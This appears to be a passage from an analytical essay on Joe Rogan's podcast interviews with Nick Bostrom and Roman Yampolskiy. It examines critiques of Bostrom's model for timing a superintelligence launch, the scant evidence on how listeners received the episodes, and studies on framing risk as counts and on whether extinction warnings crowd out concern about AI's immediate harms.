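Even modest concern for future people changes the results substantially. One commenter adapted the model to assume that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the earlier example, where a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, this assumption extends the delay from about nine years to nearly 20 and reduces the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

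Another reader found a problem that remains even if only living people count. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the fraction of humanity that would die. Suppose a superintelligence would kill 97% of people and give the other 3% their 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, which is more than 40, so the deal is worth taking under the simple model. Because the model uses only the average, it can't distinguish a gamble that everyone shares from one that sacrifices most people for the benefit of a few.

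Several commenters complained that the model treats death as the worst outcome. One of them thinks the powerful will probably align AI with their own wishes and use it to dominate everyone else forever, a danger that solving the technical problem would not prevent. If half of all failures gave people 1,400 years of life as bad as the successful future is good, the highest risk of failure at which an immediate launch is still worthwhile would fall from 97% to 65%.

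Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live much longer, and suggested medical research into ageing or preserving people's brains until someone can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer delay. In the paper he imagines a treatment that, within five years, reduces deaths from ageing by 90%. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait as would die now in just under ten years. But he said on LessWrong that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for brain preservation. He hopes AI short of superintelligence will speed up the medical research, which would be another reason to pause late.

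A commenter called the paper's figure of 1,400 more years of life after a successful launch arbitrary, and wrongly said that a million years would produce the answer "launch immediately" for all but extreme assumptions. In the example with a 50% risk, a million years shortens the best delay only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because 1,400 years already outweighs nearly everything else. Reducing the figure to 60 years has a much larger effect, lengthening the best delay to more than 19 years.

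The best launch date also depends on how long a person expects to live. On the same assumptions about risk, someone who expects to live another ten years should want a delay of about four months, while someone who expects another 60 should want a delay of nearly 13 years. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. If society gives extra weight to people who are badly off, as many philosophers think it should, the best date for society as a whole is earlier.

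Bostrom doesn't explain how these people would take part in the decision. Häggström thinks that nobody should build a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he calls it elitist that the paper doesn't address consent. Bostrom could answer that nobody has consented to the present death rate either. But the company that launches a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, unlike a heart patient who decides for herself whether to have the operation.

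Häggström also worries that policymakers will take the paper as advice, although Bostrom says it does not by itself support any policy. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, had already summarised it in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", which turns a conditional calculation about people now alive into a recommendation. Anthropic is one of the companies that would have to decide whether to pause.

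## How listeners and critics received the episodes

Häggström and the LessWrong commenters were responding to Bostrom's paper, which came out before he returned to Rogan's show, so their objections aren't evidence of what listeners thought of the episode. There is little direct evidence of how listeners received any of the three interviews.

| Episode | Views | Comments and ratings | Reactions to the episode |
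|---|---|---|---|
| #1350, Bostrom, 2019 | No dated count found | Hostile YouTube comments by 18 September 2019, according to StrikeEngine, which gives no number; no ratings found | Two blog posts in September 2019; a discussion with Lex Fridman in March 2020 |
| #2345, Yampolskiy, 2025 | No dated count found | No dated figures found | An undated Christian podcast |
| #2525, Bostrom, 2026 | No dated count found | No dated figures found | Shortform's written summary |

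The closest substitute for a view count is an average for Rogan's whole YouTube channel, which the YouTube analytics company OutlierKit put at roughly 1.8 million views per video in early July 2026, shortly before Bostrom's second episode. A few very popular videos raise that average. OutlierKit gives 7.3 million views for an interview with Bob Lazar, who says he once worked on alien spacecraft, and calls this about 7.5 times the channel's recent median. A typical recent video therefore has just under a million views.

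OutlierKit also calls the Lazar interview the channel's most-viewed video. That can't be true of the channel's whole history, because Rogan's 2018 interview with Elon Musk has tens of millions of views. Even an accurate channel average couldn't show whether Bostrom or Yampolskiy drew more viewers than usual, and it would leave out everyone who listened on Spotify or Apple.

### Was the 2019 episode widely mocked?

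Some listeners quickly mocked Bostrom's first episode, and people often say the mockery was widespread. On 13 September 2019, under a headline that crudely insulted Rogan's intelligence, a blogger called the interview fun except for the last hour, when Rogan "couldn't understand probability theory". By 18 September, commenters on Rogan's YouTube channel were "ripping into Joe", according to StrikeEngine.

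Both sources describe mockery of Rogan, not of Bostrom or his argument. The blogger had an advantage over Rogan, having posted a summary of the simulation argument four years earlier. A reader can also reread a difficult step, whereas Rogan had to follow the argument while interviewing Bostrom.

StrikeEngine's writer sided with Rogan and found the episode confusing and frustrating, but still called it a "great podcast as usual" and the dispute "a storm in a teacup".

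Lex Fridman was gentler with Rogan and Bostrom when he told Bostrom that the two had got stuck. But Fridman was hardly neutral. He said later in 2020, introducing the *Joe Rogan* episode of his own podcast, that he had been a fan of Rogan's show for over a decade and now called him a friend. Bostrom called Rogan's objection "notorious", which suggests that he had heard about it from other people too.

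"Widely" is harder to support. The evidence from 2019 consists of two small websites, and one of them reports the YouTube comments without counting them. Even a full count wouldn't show what most viewers thought, because annoyed people may be more likely to comment. To use invented numbers, suppose 1.8 million people watched and 10% of them thought Rogan was being obtuse. If 1% of those viewers left a comment, and only 0.05% of the others did, there would be 1,800 hostile comments and 810 friendly ones. About 69% of the comments would be hostile, although 90% of viewers had no complaint.

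Bostrom's clearer explanation on Fridman's podcast probably reached far fewer people. The clip *Nick Bostrom on the Joe Rogan Podcast Conversation About the Simulation* had 81,458 views by September 2025, five and a half years after its release. An average video on Rogan's channel gets about 22 times as many. More people will have heard the explanation in Fridman's full interview, but many viewers who saw Bostrom fail to convince Rogan probably never heard it.

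### What people took from Yampolskiy's episode

Yampolskiy went on the show to warn about AI, but one Christian podcaster was more interested in what he said about simulations, which took up only about 25 minutes of an interview lasting more than two hours. The podcast episode *joe rogans mind bending chat simulation theory vs faith* looks for parallels between simulation theory and Christian teaching. It also considers whether Rogan's openness to every idea conflicts with a commitment to one truth.

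The religious comparison isn't new. On his website, Bostrom quotes the philosopher David Pearce, who suggested that the simulation argument might be the first interesting case for a Creator in two millennia. Bostrom calls this an "exaggerated compliment", which is fair because the argument doesn't establish that anyone created our world, and a simulator wouldn't have to be good, eternal or even interested in us.

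The best-known expert objections to Yampolskiy's position matter for deciding whether he is right, but they don't show how AI researchers rated his performance in this interview, because they are not reviews of it. In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy had already quoted Tobias Baumann and Paul Christiano, who are more hopeful about controlling AI. Fourteen months after the episode, Heidy Khlaaf objected that extinction forecasts must be falsifiable, but she was discussing such forecasts in general.

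Some people who worry about AI had already seen that Rogan's show could help them. In June 2025, after Rogan attacked the proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation, one of them pointed out online that he has a large audience and a lot of political influence. The same person was surprised that Rogan hadn't connected the ban with Trump's supporters in venture capital. Marc Andreessen, one of those investors, had recently criticised the Biden administration's approach to AI on the show, and Rogan had seemed to agree with him.

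Rogan's agreement during an interview is weak evidence of what he will think afterwards. He can sound persuaded by an investor who wants less regulation and later be appalled by a plan to prevent regulation.

Yampolskiy may also be a risky spokesman for people who want AI regulated but think the danger is much smaller than he does. A 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify strict rules, but a listener who finds 99.9% absurd may dismiss the smaller figure too. Alternatively, 10% may sound moderate by comparison. The reactions to this episode don't show which effect was stronger.

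### What stayed with Rogan

Rogan still held his objection to the simulation argument after Bostrom replied to it in 2019. He put nearly the same objection to Yampolskiy several times in 2025, and Yampolskiy did not persuade him either.

Rogan also stayed worried about AI. *Controversial Podcaster Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI* (West, 2026), a tabloid article, reports that he was worried about the technology's growth despite President Trump's position on it. The headline quotes him as saying "We're in trouble". The article was published on 30 September, 11 weeks after Bostrom's second appearance and nearly 15 months after Yampolskiy's.

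Rogan was already frightened when he invited Yampolskiy, so his alarm can't simply be credited to him. Rogan's remark that "we're in trouble" is also consistent with Bostrom's view that superintelligence is dangerous but may be worth the risk, so it doesn't show that Rogan accepts Yampolskiy's view that control is impossible. Yampolskiy's influence would be clearer if Rogan repeated one of his specific arguments, such as the claim that a system making billions of decisions must eventually fail.

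### Are counts easier to grasp than probabilities?

Many of those who mocked Rogan presumably thought a cleverer host would have followed Bostrom. Experiments suggest that wording also affects how well people understand probability. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students 15 problems in different versions. In one problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without the disease. The students had to work out how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer.

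Most people guess far too high. The problem is easier with whole numbers. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and eight of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So eight of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or about 8%. With the standard wording, the students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problem used percentages and in 46% when it used counts.

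Later studies confirmed the benefit but found lower success rates. McDowell and Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, combined 226 results from 35 articles. On average, about 4% of people solved such problems when given probabilities, and about 24% did when given counts.

These results favour the explanation Bostrom gave Fridman, in which he counted simulated and unsimulated people, over the one he gave Rogan, in which he compared long and short periods. But the experiments don't show that counting would have persuaded Rogan. The cancer problem is hard because people have to combine three percentages, whereas someone told that ten out of every eleven people like them are simulated has hardly any arithmetic left to do.

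Rogan had difficulty with the next step, applying that share to himself. A woman with a positive test has no obvious reason to think she is an exception among the 103, but Rogan thought that "not yet" made him an exception.

Stating the same risk as a count instead of a percentage can also change how people feel about it. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from hospital. 21% refused when they read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, and 41% refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would do so.

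The likely reason is that "20 out of every 100" makes people picture 20 violent patients. Bostrom's comparison of deaths during a 25-minute delay with deaths in the 11 September 2001 attacks may work similarly, by turning an abstract death rate into an event that listeners remember.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics say warnings like Yampolskiy's distract the public from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

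The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People worried much more about the latter, whatever they had read. So the critics' fear looks mistaken, at least about a headline's initial effect.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so they could conclude that the headlines caused the difference. The comments on Rogan's episodes can't show whether the episodes caused listeners' fears, because people who already fear AI may be more likely to choose an interview about it. The audience at the Harvard event, for example, was far more worried than AI researchers before any speaker tried to persuade them.

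But reading a headline takes a few seconds, while Yampolskiy talked for more than two hours to a host whom listeners trust and who kept agreeing with him. The episode could have a much larger effect than a headline, or listeners could get used to the idea of extinction and stop finding it frightening. Someone can also become more worried about extinction without thinking it is anywhere near 99.9% likely. Bostrom's 2026 episode is even harder to compare with the experiments, because he presented the dangers and benefits of superintelligence together, while the headlines presented them separately.

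Research on frightening messages in general may indicate whether listeners would act. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 groups with a total of 27,372 people. Such messages usually moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, and they worked better when they told people how to deal with the danger.

Yampolskiy told Rogan's listeners little about what they could do themselves. He argued that no technical solution exists, and the remedies he suggested at the end were mostly for company leaders and legislators. This suggests that the interview was better at alarming people than at getting them to act. But many studies of frightening messages concern health risks that people can reduce themselves, for example by giving up smoking, so the findings may not apply to superintelligence, a risk no listener can reduce alone. A direct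 test would assign people at random to hear either Yampolskiy's episode or an unrelated one, then ask them several weeks later what they believed and had done.
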